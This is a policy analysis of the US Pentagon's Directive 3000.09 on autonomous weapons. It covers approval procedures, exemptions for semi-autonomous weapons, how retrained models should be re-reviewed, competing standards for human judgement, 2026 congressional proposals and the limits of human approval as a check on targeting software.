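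### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon that falls outside the directive's exemptions must be approved twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The second comes from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The directive requires all three to approve each time, so any one of them can block the weapon unless a superior intervenes.

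In the first round, the officials mostly check designs and plans. They must verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that it takes account of risks to anyone who is not a target, and that there are plans to test the system. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. By the second round, the service must have demonstrated much of this in practice. The officials also check that troops have adequate training, that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour quickly, and that someone will monitor changes in the data, the surroundings and the way forces use the weapon.

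Formal development starts fairly late, when a team may already have spent years on prototypes. For the largest programmes it begins at "Milestone B", the decision to enter engineering development, and for others it begins after a preliminary design review. A weapon that the Pentagon buys ready-made appears to need only the approval before fielding, by which time the supplier has already settled the design.

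The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review. The first, and probably the largest, is semi-autonomous weapons that are not intended to act autonomously in any mode. The second is autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. These must have an operator who can intervene, and they may attack only objects such as missiles and drones, not people. The third is weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on similar terms, and the fourth is weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone's radio.

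The vehicle-recognition model could go into three products. A drone that attacks only the tank an operator has marked is exempt from senior review, as is a supervised gun that shoots down drones approaching a crewed base. A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever the model labels as a tank needs both rounds of approval. A version that can switch between attacking a marked tank and searching for targets also needs both rounds, even if the army expects to use the search mode only occasionally.

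The weak point is who decides that a weapon is exempt from senior review. The directive calls for written documentation of this decision before development and again before fielding, but the working group advises on whether a weapon needs the review only when a service or agency asks. A programme manager who is short of time therefore has a reason to describe the weapon as semi-autonomous and not ask for advice. That description depends on the weapon's intended use, and Just Security notes that some weapons could operate without an operator and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

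Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. An investigator could detect a breach if a drone logged its operating mode and the person who marked each target. Without such logs, the wreckage of the drone and a burned tank would give little indication of who or what had selected the target.

### What Congress and the public learn

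The Pentagon publishes the procedure but very little about its results. Human Rights Watch cites a statement from 2019, seven years after the directive took effect, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) whether they had approved any autonomous weapons or to discuss particular weapons under review. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review stops bad projects, approves everything, or rarely happens because most weapons are exempt.

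Public statements can also be misleading. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive does not require this, and it lets officials approve weapons that select and attack targets without an operator in the loop.

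Congress has gradually obtained more information through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe three reporting duties that Congress has added. The 2024 law introduced the briefings on changes to the directive. The 2025 law requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Under the 2026 law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long the waiver should last.

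These reports let a few members of Congress ask whether a need is still urgent. However, the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice when it extends a waiver past its expected end. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring updates on extensions and on waivers with no end date. A more basic problem is that a committee hears about a waiver up to a month after the decision, when troops may already have used the weapon.

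The House and Senate drafts of the 2027 law would turn some of this policy into statute. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its rules and would require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and stop an autonomous system's use of force. The Senate draft sets more detailed minimum standards. NOTUS reports that it would also require the Pentagon to report incidents and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The Senate draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the present procedure would survive. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to reconsider them before they became badly outdated.

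Even good rules may not change practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on Pentagon AI projects that included target-recognition and counter-camouflage weapons. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials acknowledged that the department's projects did not always closely follow its own AI guidelines. Those guidelines cover more than the senior review, so the admission does not show that anyone fielded an autonomous weapon without the required signatures. But it is a good reason to want evidence of compliance as well as the policy itself.

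### British approvals

Britain's JSP 936 policy applies to AI throughout defence, whereas the American senior review under Directive 3000.09 applies to a particular category of weapon. The directive does not cover a surveillance drone that passes coordinates to a gun crew, but in Britain that drone would need documented data, independent verification and somebody to take responsibility for its risks. The British scope seems better, since a false label can kill the same people whether it goes to a gun crew or to a weapon on the drone.

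The British system has a different weakness. An American programme that lacks a required signature needs a waiver to proceed, but a British programme with incomplete test evidence may be able to go ahead if a named person accepts the risk. An inspector could easily check that this person signed, but would find it much harder to show that the risk was too great to accept.

Each main British defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who oversees how the organisation applies the policy. An inspector can question this officer about a whole group of projects. The role works as a control only if the officer can delay a project that a more senior commander wants.

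Legal review is a firmer requirement because Britain, as a party to Additional Protocol I, has a treaty duty to review new weapons. The person responsible for the AI risk cannot accept an unlawful weapon on the ministry's behalf, however useful it might be. The duty applies to weapons and methods of warfare, but states may disagree about whether it covers a program that only recommends targets.

### When a model is retrained overnight

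Approval procedures developed for hardware work best when the product stays the same. Suppose the Pentagon has approved a drone that searches an area and attacks tanks by itself. Enemy crews start covering their tanks with new netting, and the drone fails to detect them. Engineers retrain the model overnight on that day's footage. By six in the morning the retrained model can detect the netted tanks, and a brigade wants to use it at seven.

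Under the directive, a modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside the earlier approval. The netting is a countermeasure, and the new weights arguably change the algorithm. Whether they require a new review depends largely on how broadly officials wrote the original approval. If it covered tanks with improvised camouflage, the brigade can argue that nothing important has changed. If it covered only the vehicles in the original test set, almost any retraining could require a new review with three signatures.

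The rules on testing are somewhat clearer. After any later change, testers must confirm that critical safety features still work, using automated tools where feasible. Each new "operating state" needs its own tests, and changes to how the weapon moves between states may require new operational testing of the whole system. The drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Retraining doesn't alter these states or the permitted moves between them, but it changes which objects make the drone go from searching to attacking. A test office that looked only for new states would miss this change, which is the update's most important effect.

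The directive is also unclear about whether new weights count as an intended "modification", which requires a legal review. If every update counts, a drone updated daily might need a legal review each day, but if none do, a model could change a great deal through small updates without another review.

A clearer rule would name the event that triggers a new review. Each possible trigger has a cost.

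| A new review is required when... | What the rule would miss | What it would delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone changes the weights | A move to a new region with the same weights | Every correction, however small |
| Engineers change the program's code or structure | Retraining that leaves the code alone | Routine code maintenance |
| The target list, mission or region changes | A model that applies the same labels differently | Urgent moves to another front |
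| Scores on a fixed test fall below a threshold | Faults in conditions missing from the test | Useful updates that fail by chance |
| A set share of the model's answers changes | Rare but serious new mistakes | Large improvements |
| A set period has passed | Anything that goes wrong earlier | Weapons that have not changed |
| Troops report a serious incident | Faults nobody notices or reports | Little, but the harm has already happened |

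Requiring a full review for every change of weights is the easiest rule to enforce, because a digital fingerprint shows whether the file has changed. It would also overwhelm the reviewers. Retraining the models for 20 types of drone every night would produce 600 new models in 30 days. If each review took three weeks, the approved model would be about 20 versions behind when it reached the troops, and the enemy might have changed its netting again. Units would be tempted to load the newer weights without permission.

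A rule based on test scores would be much faster, since a computer can run a model on thousands of stored images within hours. However, the overall score can improve even as a dangerous kind of mistake becomes more common. On a test of 2,000 vehicles, the new model might identify 1,860 correctly, compared with 1,800 for the old one, but mistake six of the 50 ambulances for armoured carriers, up from one. Like a purchasing contract, the rule needs separate limits for the most serious mistakes, and enough test images to measure them.

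If engineers repeatedly see the model's mistakes on the same test images, they will gradually fit the model to those images. An independent office could keep the images secret, report only whether the model passed, and replace some of the images regularly. But it would have to explain failures well enough for engineers to fix them, which makes complete secrecy difficult.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a rule requires a new review when an update changes more than 1 per cent of the model's answers compared with the previous version. Nightly updates could each stay within this limit and still change up to 30 per cent of the answers in a month. Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version would solve this.

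A sensible arrangement would probably combine several triggers for full review. Senior officials would approve a range of changes in advance, specifying the target types, regions, seasons, sources of training data and maximum error rates. Updates within the range would go through automatic tests and a short check by an independent tester. An update outside the range, or too many accumulated changes, would require another full review. The first few drones with new weights could be limited to targets selected by a person, so that the model's mistakes would appear in the logs before it could start attacks by itself.

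Such a system would still handle deliberate deception poorly. For example, the enemy could paint a stripe first on decoys and later on real tanks. A delay of a day or two would give analysts time to compare the footage with other intelligence, though they might still not notice anything.

The ministry also needs a way to enforce the result. It could build the drone to accept only weights that carry the test office's digital signature, a code that outsiders cannot easily forge. To run unapproved weights, a unit would then have to defeat the drone's security or replace its computer, and either would be good evidence of a deliberate breach. The weights already on the drone should remain available as a fallback, because a lost connection to the test office could otherwise leave soldiers without a working weapon.

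### New Pentagon bodies for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon is reorganising the people who build, buy and use autonomous systems while it revises the rules. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, led by Lieutenant General Stephen Marks, already existed when NSPM-11 appeared. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems with a direct reporting line. On 30 September he announced plans for a much larger body, the Autonomous Warfare Command.

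The Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a planning team called Project Agincourt wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. In a memo of 30 November, the team set deadlines of 31 December for discussing the command's proposed purchasing and "service-like" powers with Congress and 7 January for nominating a commander. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

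These powers matter for approval because Directive 3000.09 gives different duties to those who develop weapons and those who use them. The army, navy and air force design and test weapons, arrange legal reviews and submit autonomous weapons for senior approval. The combatant commands, which direct operations, must use the weapons within the limits of that approval. An Autonomous Warfare Command with service-like powers could have both sets of duties. It might learn from operations and correct faults faster than separate organisations could, but the people who wanted a weapon for an upcoming operation might also supervise the tests that could delay it.

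Special Operations Command already combines these roles, and the directive names its commander alongside the heads of the services. The next revision could also name the head of the new command. Without that change, the senior review would still apply to the new command's weapons, because the directive covers the whole department, but it would be less clear who had to arrange the tests and submit the weapons for approval.

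The reviewers are not independent of the Pentagon's push for AI. An autonomous weapon needs the approval of the under secretary for research and engineering before development. In June 2026 Emil Michael held that post, and he had led the negotiations to remove Anthropic's limits on Claude. He would be judging projects that his own department was under orders to accelerate, though he may be well qualified to judge the technology.

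### How fast approval should be

Those who want faster approval point out that delay can also kill people. Suppose a base faces 50 attack drones a week and its defences stop 30. If an update would stop 40, each week of delay lets ten more through. Reviewers who consider only the harm a new system might cause will tend to leave troops with an old one that is worse. Hegseth took this view of AI in general in a January 2026 strategy memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

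Drone defence has become the main example of the push for faster approval. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (2026). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to shorten approvals for buying and fielding these defences. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) describes those approvals as historically lengthy. The new command is also meant to address a purchasing system that cannot keep pace with technology, according to Oliverio's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

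However, the example is a poor argument for weakening the senior review. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed base against drones are already exempt, as are anti-drone jammers. Any delays in fielding these defences are more likely to come from purchasing, funding, ordinary testing or production. Removing the three signatures would mainly speed up other weapons, including offensive ones that search for targets, which there is often less reason to rush.

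Testing causes some delays. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) summarises a GAO report that made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies so that troops get weapons sooner. The GAO wanted both better testing and faster delivery, and the two can be compatible. Testers who join a project early can find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and a permanent library of test images saves each programme from building its own.

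Rules can also become obsolete. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI could be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official responsible for the 2023 revision, said he had helped draft it to adapt to new technology. He was not very worried about another update, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that miss or attack their own troops, but their incentive to protect foreign civilians is less direct. They also cannot ensure that a weapon is reliable if nobody has had time to measure its reliability.

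The main political challenge came from Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran. In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and from AI systems that recommend targets. He put this question ahead of harm to civilians, which was shrewd because even an official who gives little weight to foreign casualties has to explain why faster approval will not kill American soldiers.

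Gallego also warned that if an autonomous weapon killed an ally's soldiers or civilians, that ally might withdraw access to bases and airspace that American forces depend on. An enemy could therefore try to trick a hastily tested weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk, whether it had briefed allies about weapons in or crossing their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

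Gallego gave Hegseth until 26 June to reply. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the Pentagon has generally revealed little about how it applies the directive. Gallego wrote the letter a week after the order, before there was a new text to judge, so it does not show that the revision will be unsafe, but his questions would make a good checklist for judging a new text.

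Security testing is the stage most relevant to deliberately provoked incidents. An ordinary trial might fly the drone over a hundred tanks and a hundred buses. Testers worried about Gallego's scenario would also try to make a friendly vehicle look hostile, for example by copying an enemy pattern onto it or interfering with the drone's navigation near a border. These extra tests require specialists, and skipping them would save time without changing the headline accuracy figure.

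Cutting the operational test office's budget by two-thirds, as has been proposed, would make such work harder. The office sets standards for operational testing, approves test plans for the largest programmes and decides how services collect data after initial testing. The directive leaves several decisions about retesting changed weapons to the office's director. After the cut, the office would probably have to oversee fewer programmes or examine each one less closely, just as nightly retraining was increasing the number of models to check. Cutting duplicated work might save some money. The services could do more of the testing themselves, but they want the weapons, so they are a poor substitute for an outside evaluator.

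Faster approval therefore needs more testing capacity, at least at first. In the example of the base, a four-week wait for approval would let about 40 extra drones through. A two-day test would let through about three, and testers might discover that the update sometimes mistakes a friendly helicopter for an attack drone. A ministry that wants to save the other 26 days should pay for testers, ranges and prepared images in advance, so it does not have to choose between a month's delay and no test.

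More weapons testing would not address some causes of mistaken attacks. Early in the war with Iran, according to NOTUS, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The missile may have performed as its testers expected. Preventing such an attack would have required someone to check the target record, which the approval of a weapon does not cover.

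## What "semi-autonomous" and "human judgment" mean

American weapons that count as semi-autonomous are exempt from the senior review. Whether a weapon qualifies depends on a few words in Directive 3000.09, and most of them are less precise than they seem.

### The wording of the American definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Software that labels 30 vehicles in a video as tanks has not selected a target, because it has not chosen any of them to attack. The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target, but a person has to keep control of the decision about which targets to attack. The software can still have a lot of influence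 on that decision. If it shows the operator only one of the 30 tanks and the operator approves the attack, a person has selected the target, but the software has in effect ruled out the other 29.

The directive does not define "engage", but it describes an "unintended engagement" as a use of force, so engaging a target presumably means using force against it. It is less clear when an engagement starts. For a drone that dives into its target, it could start at launch, at the beginning of the dive or when the drone explodes. If it starts at launch, the operator has to choose the target before the drone leaves, but if it starts with the dive, the operator can choose in flight. A Senate bill, S. 4697, would put the semi-autonomous category into law using the words "previously selected by a human operator", according to the text on GovInfo. The word "previously" makes it explicit that the selection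 comes first, but does not limit how long before the attack the operator may make it.

A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. Just Security infers from the repeated word "particular" that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but notes that the Pentagon does not explain how narrowly a group must be defined. The term has at least two possible readings, which can cover different targets once the targets move. A group could be ten particular tanks wherever they go, or it could be whatever tanks are in a certain field at a certain time.

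The words "intended to" in the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon cause the most trouble, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose crews have orders never to let it, fits both definitions. The exemption from senior review depends on how the weapon is intended to be used.

A decent argument for this is that engineers could probably make many guided weapons choose their own targets by changing the software, so a test based on capability might send a large part of the arsenal to senior review, including weapons that nobody plans to use that way. But an inspector cannot tell how a drone is meant to be used by examining it, and a commander can change the intended use with an order. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones could plausibly count as autonomous by some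 measures. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which would make them semi-autonomous in use.

### Five weapons near the boundary

The table gives the most natural reading of the 2023 directive for five weapons and, for each, one change of settings that would probably move it across the boundary. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into it.

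| Weapon | Likely category | Setting that could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A homing missile fired at a chosen ship | Semi-autonomous | Attack another ship if the seeker does not find the first |
| A drone that follows a locked target after losing its radio link | Semi-autonomous | Look for a similar vehicle if the first one disappears |
| A loitering munition sent to hit any tank in an area | Autonomous | Wait for an operator to approve each tank |
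| A swarm given one formation of tanks | Semi-autonomous while the formation is identifiable | Keep hunting after the formation breaks up |
| A weapon whose operator approves targets proposed by software | Semi-autonomous | Attack unless the operator objects in time |

Suppose a frigate's crew selects an enemy destroyer and fires a missile that switches on its seeker only near the end of its flight. Nobody confirms which ship the seeker locks on to. The directive still treats the missile as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view. A ship moving at 30 knots can travel about 5.5 kilometres during a six-minute flight, so the destroyer could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 100 square kilometres. That circle may contain no other ship in open ocean but several in a busy strait, where a crew that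 followed its procedures perfectly could still hit a tanker. The directive sets no minimum probability that only the selected target will be in view, so the missile would still count as semi-autonomous in the strait, although the attack would be riskier and possibly unlawful.

The drone that loses its link is similar. An operator marks a lorry, a jammer cuts the connection, and the drone keeps following the lorry and dives. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target in this way. The directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to home in on a target that a person has selected, so the drone stays in that category as long as it is still meant to attack the same lorry. If the lorry passes behind a barn and a similar one comes out, the drone may follow the wrong one by mistake, but this doesn't change its category. A longer search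 is harder to classify, because the directive doesn't say how long a drone can search before it is choosing a new target. Software that looks for the lorry for two seconds is plausibly still following it, but software that takes two minutes and accepts the closest match is choosing a new target.

In this case, nobody can call off the drone once the link is gone, yet it still counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose the lorry. An "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, by contrast, must let a person stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A weapon that nobody can stop may therefore face less scrutiny than one that a person can stop. The usual defence compares the drone to a shell, which cannot be recalled either, but a shell lands within a minute or two. A drone may follow a lorry for much longer, and a bus could pull up beside it in that time.

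The loitering munition sent to hit any tank is the clearest case, because the operator has chosen a type of target and a place, and the directive excludes types. Limiting the area reduces the possible harm, but the operator has still chosen a type rather than a group. Such weapons have existed since at least the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy could find and attack enemy radar transmitters. Just Security reports that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone can find, select and attack targets without an operator. But CSIS writes that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest.

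Even this case becomes unclear if the area is small enough. Suppose a reconnaissance drone has just counted three tanks in a walled yard and no others nearby. Orders to attack "any tank in the yard" and "those three tanks" would produce the same attack, but the first names a class and the second a specific group. A programme could therefore get its weapon labelled semi-autonomous by telling crews to define small target areas. That seems acceptable when the area is a yard and the imagery is a minute old, but if the area covers 50 square kilometres and the imagery is three hours old, nobody can honestly say which tanks they selected.

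Requiring an operator to approve each tank would make the munition semi-autonomous, as long as crews have no approved way to turn the requirement off. Outsiders may not be able to tell which setting a crew used. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against convoys and retreating forces in Libya, without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and maintains that an operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

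Just Security uses a hypothetical drone swarm to test the meaning of "specific target group". A brigade sends the swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time it arrives the tanks have scattered for cover. The order named a particular formation, which the directive gives as an example of a valid group. The swarm's software is also allowed to decide which drone attacks which tank, because a person has already selected all the tanks. However, it is hard to tell which tanks were in the formation. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have gone 10 kilometres in any direction, so the search area would exceed 300 square kilometres.

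Suppose the formation had ten tanks and the swarm finds 14. At least four were never selected, and limiting the swarm to ten attacks would not help because it cannot identify the original ten. If a reconnaissance drone had tracked each tank continuously, the swarm could still attack the original group. Without such tracking, it would attack any tank in an area, as the loitering munition does. A sensible setting would make the selection expire after a few minutes, or when the tanks spread beyond a certain distance, and require an operator to choose again. Just Security notes that it is unclear how far the commander who approved the first attack would be responsible for unlawful attacks after the formation broke up.

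When software proposes targets and an operator approves them, the weapon is semi-autonomous as long as it cannot fire without that approval. This classification does not depend on how well the operator judges the targets. The directive's definition sets no minimum time for the decision and does not specify what the operator must see, so approving 40 targets with one click counts the same as spending a minute on one, although one could argue that a single click does not select each target. If the weapon instead fires unless the operator objects within ten seconds, it can attack without further action by a person and is autonomous, even though its screen may look almost the same.

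The CSIS proposal to count targeting software as a weapon in its own right would clearly cover software that sends drones to targets by itself, but not software that has to wait for approval. A manufacturer might argue that each drone is semi-autonomous because it attacks only the target it receives. That argument is already weak under the directive, where an "operator" is a person. If only software chose the target, no operator selected it. CSIS's wording would still help by placing the software under the directive, so that a programme could not avoid the question by submitting the drones alone.

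### Four standards for the human role

The definitions classify weapons but do not specify how much a person should have to do. People on different sides of the debate use four main phrases for this human role and sometimes treat them as equivalent.

"In the loop" usually means that the weapon cannot attack until a person has selected or approved the target. Academics use the phrase widely, and it roughly matches the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category. The strongest objection to requiring approval is that some incoming attacks leave too little time for it. If 20 missiles appear nine kilometres away at 300 metres a second, the defenders have 30 seconds, or a second and a half for each missile. An operator who has to approve each shot separately will probably let some missiles through.

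Three members of the US House of Representatives, from both parties, tried to deal with this in July 2026. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported that their Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would exempt missile defences and require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any other intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The word "or" weakens the rule considerably, because a military could choose oversight if it found approval inconvenient.

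The bill's other main requirement may do more. For five years, commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. This would cover the fifth weapon in the table, which the senior review does not. But a second source helps only if its information is independent and current. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) reports that the technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed the strike on the Iranian girls' school on a database that nobody had updated since the building was part of a military compound. If a commander had checked the target against a list compiled without AI that had the same old entry, the two sources would have agreed.

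With a person "on the loop", the weapon can attack by itself while somebody watches and can stop it. This is close to the Pentagon's operator-supervised category, and Anduril has used the phrase to market the Altius. The arrangement suits defence against missiles and lets one person supervise many drones. However, the supervisor needs enough time, enough information and a working link to stop an attack. If a drone hits its target two seconds after selecting it and the video arrives one second late, the supervisor has one second to notice an ambulance and react.

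The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and to commanders as well as operators. In practice, the directive requires training, controls that operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the weapon is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The judgment can come well before the attack, for example when a commander decides where a weapon may search, for how long and for what.

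The United States told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the circumstances. A gun defending a ship in open water needs different rules from a drone over a town. But this flexibility also makes the standard very hard to breach. An investigator who thinks a commander exercised too little judgement has no minimum to compare it with, and the commander can nearly always reply that it was appropriate for that mission.

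US policy therefore does not require a person in the loop for every engagement, as the exemption for supervised missile defences shows. Breaking Defense (2023) quoted a Pentagon official as saying that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. According to Just Security, the natural reading is nevertheless that American forces are not currently authorised to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons. There is little support for this in the text, which sets out how officials would authorise such a weapon. Just Security also reports no known US deployment of one, but this is fairly weak evidence because the Pentagon reveals little about its reviews.

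The Red Cross and many states prefer "meaningful human control". Its supporters generally want the person to understand the weapon and the situation well enough to foresee the effects, and to be able to change or prevent them. An operator who approves 40 targets with one click may be "in the loop" without meeting this standard.

Critics can fairly reply that "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate", and Just Security considers the two phrases equally ambiguous. It is also unclear when "control" may end. Nobody controls an artillery shell in flight, but few people would say that its crew lacked meaningful control over the attack. If control can end at launch, it is unclear why it could not also end when a commander sends out a loitering munition with tight limits. If it must continue until impact, the standard would rule out many ordinary guided missiles. A workable standard would have to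 specify what the person must know, how old that knowledge may be and how much the situation may change before the weapon strikes.

People also use the phrase for rules that require less. According to the Office of Representative Sara Jacobs (2026), a sponsor of the House bill, the veterans' group Common Defense endorsed the bill as ensuring "meaningful human control", but the bill would accept oversight alone.

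### The Senate committee's attempt to make the standard concrete

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a draft defence bill that would have turned "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Pentagon policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the wording to a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. The draft also included substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who voted against the whole package because of its cost and the president's conduct towards Congress over the war with Iran.

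The committee kept the undefined phrase and added a second one, which would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that this would effectively override the June 2026 presidential memorandum by preventing the removal of people from the chain of decisions that leads to an attack. The wording seems weaker than that, because a commander can be held responsible for an attack even if the weapon selected every target itself. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on autonomous lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", but the strictness of such a ban depends on what "appropriate" means.

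The more useful part is a list of requirements for the weapon. Operators must be able to supervise it and to intervene or end its use of force. It must have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control and give its controllers adequate monitoring data. It must also record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and comply with international law and the military's own rules.

These duties would be hard to apply to the drone that loses its link. The drone cannot send monitoring data or accept a command to stop, and its operator cannot take manual control, because the jamming that makes a fail-safe necessary also blocks the operator's signals. The duties could be read strictly, so that the drone must break off its attack, which would give an enemy with a jammer an easy defence, or leniently, so that supervision is required only while the link works. A separate Senate bill, S. 4682,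 is lenient about very similar duties. According to the text on GovInfo, they apply "to the maximum extent practicable", and operators must be able to supervise and intervene "when appropriate given system design". Under that wording, a company could design a drone without a radio and argue that supervision was inappropriate for that design.

Manual control also requires people who still know how to do the job. A crew that has relied on automatic targeting for two years may have little idea how to target manually under fire, even if the manual switch works. The committee's draft included a proposal by Kelly and the Republican Tom Cotton for the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential fighting skills.

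The duty to keep targeting records is probably the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can see whether the records exist. A weapon could store its operating mode, the operator's name, and the image, label and confidence score behind each attack. This would settle many arguments about the five cases, such as whether the swarm had an unexpired selection. "Logic" is harder to record, because a trained model can produce a label and a score, such as "tank" at 0.93, but usually not a reliable reason for them. Many drones destroy themselves when they attack, so they would have to transmit their records beforehand, and a jammed drone might be unable to.

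The committee also proposed a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Over time, this could help officials define "appropriate" more precisely. For example, if several units had hit the wrong vehicle after letting a drone search for two minutes, officials would have a good reason to set a shorter limit.

The draft is much clearer about nuclear weapons. It would forbid using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", with no reference to appropriate judgement. It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. A human would have to make the launch decision, but the rule does little about the quality of the information behind it. A person could still order a launch because a program had wrongly reported incoming missiles.

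House and Senate negotiators had to combine this draft with a shorter House version that left more to the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement does not mention the rules on autonomous weapons. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on autonomy for uncrewed surface vessels and on standards for autonomous defences against small drones. No section heading in its titles on procurement and research refers to human judgement or responsibility in the use of force. Such a rule could be in a later title, so these headings do not show whether the Senate's standards survived. On 8 December the bill still needed final votes in both chambers and the president's signature, so none of those standards was yet law.

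## Whether a person's approval works as a control

When a drone waits for approval before each attack, or a program only recommends targets, armed forces rely on the person who approves the target to catch the software's mistakes. During the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast. He also said that AI could turn processes that used to take hours or even days into seconds. People may have spent some of those hours checking targets, so the speedup could undermine his promise. Witnesses at a congressional hearing made much the same point, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

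### What a reviewer needs to catch a mistake

Suppose the vehicle model labels a lorry as a missile launcher and an officer has to approve the attack. The officer needs enough time to look at the evidence, which has to include something besides the model's own output, such as a second camera angle or a recent report from someone nearby, because a cropped picture marked "launcher" shows only whether the label is plausible. The officer also has to know what a score of 0.9 means and how the model tends to fail, such as by confusing fuel tankers with launchers at dusk. The officer must also be free to refuse. If approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation to a commander who wants 50 strikes by evening, the officer will probably refuse only in the most obvious cases.

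Too little of any one of these can make the others useless. An officer with an hour to decide and a patient commander still cannot tell from a ten-year-old photograph that a barracks has become a clinic. The legal standards for human judgement set no minimum for any of them, so a force can truthfully report that a person approved every attack, even if that person had no real chance of noticing an error.

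### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a danger because no alarm sounded. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery's software classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

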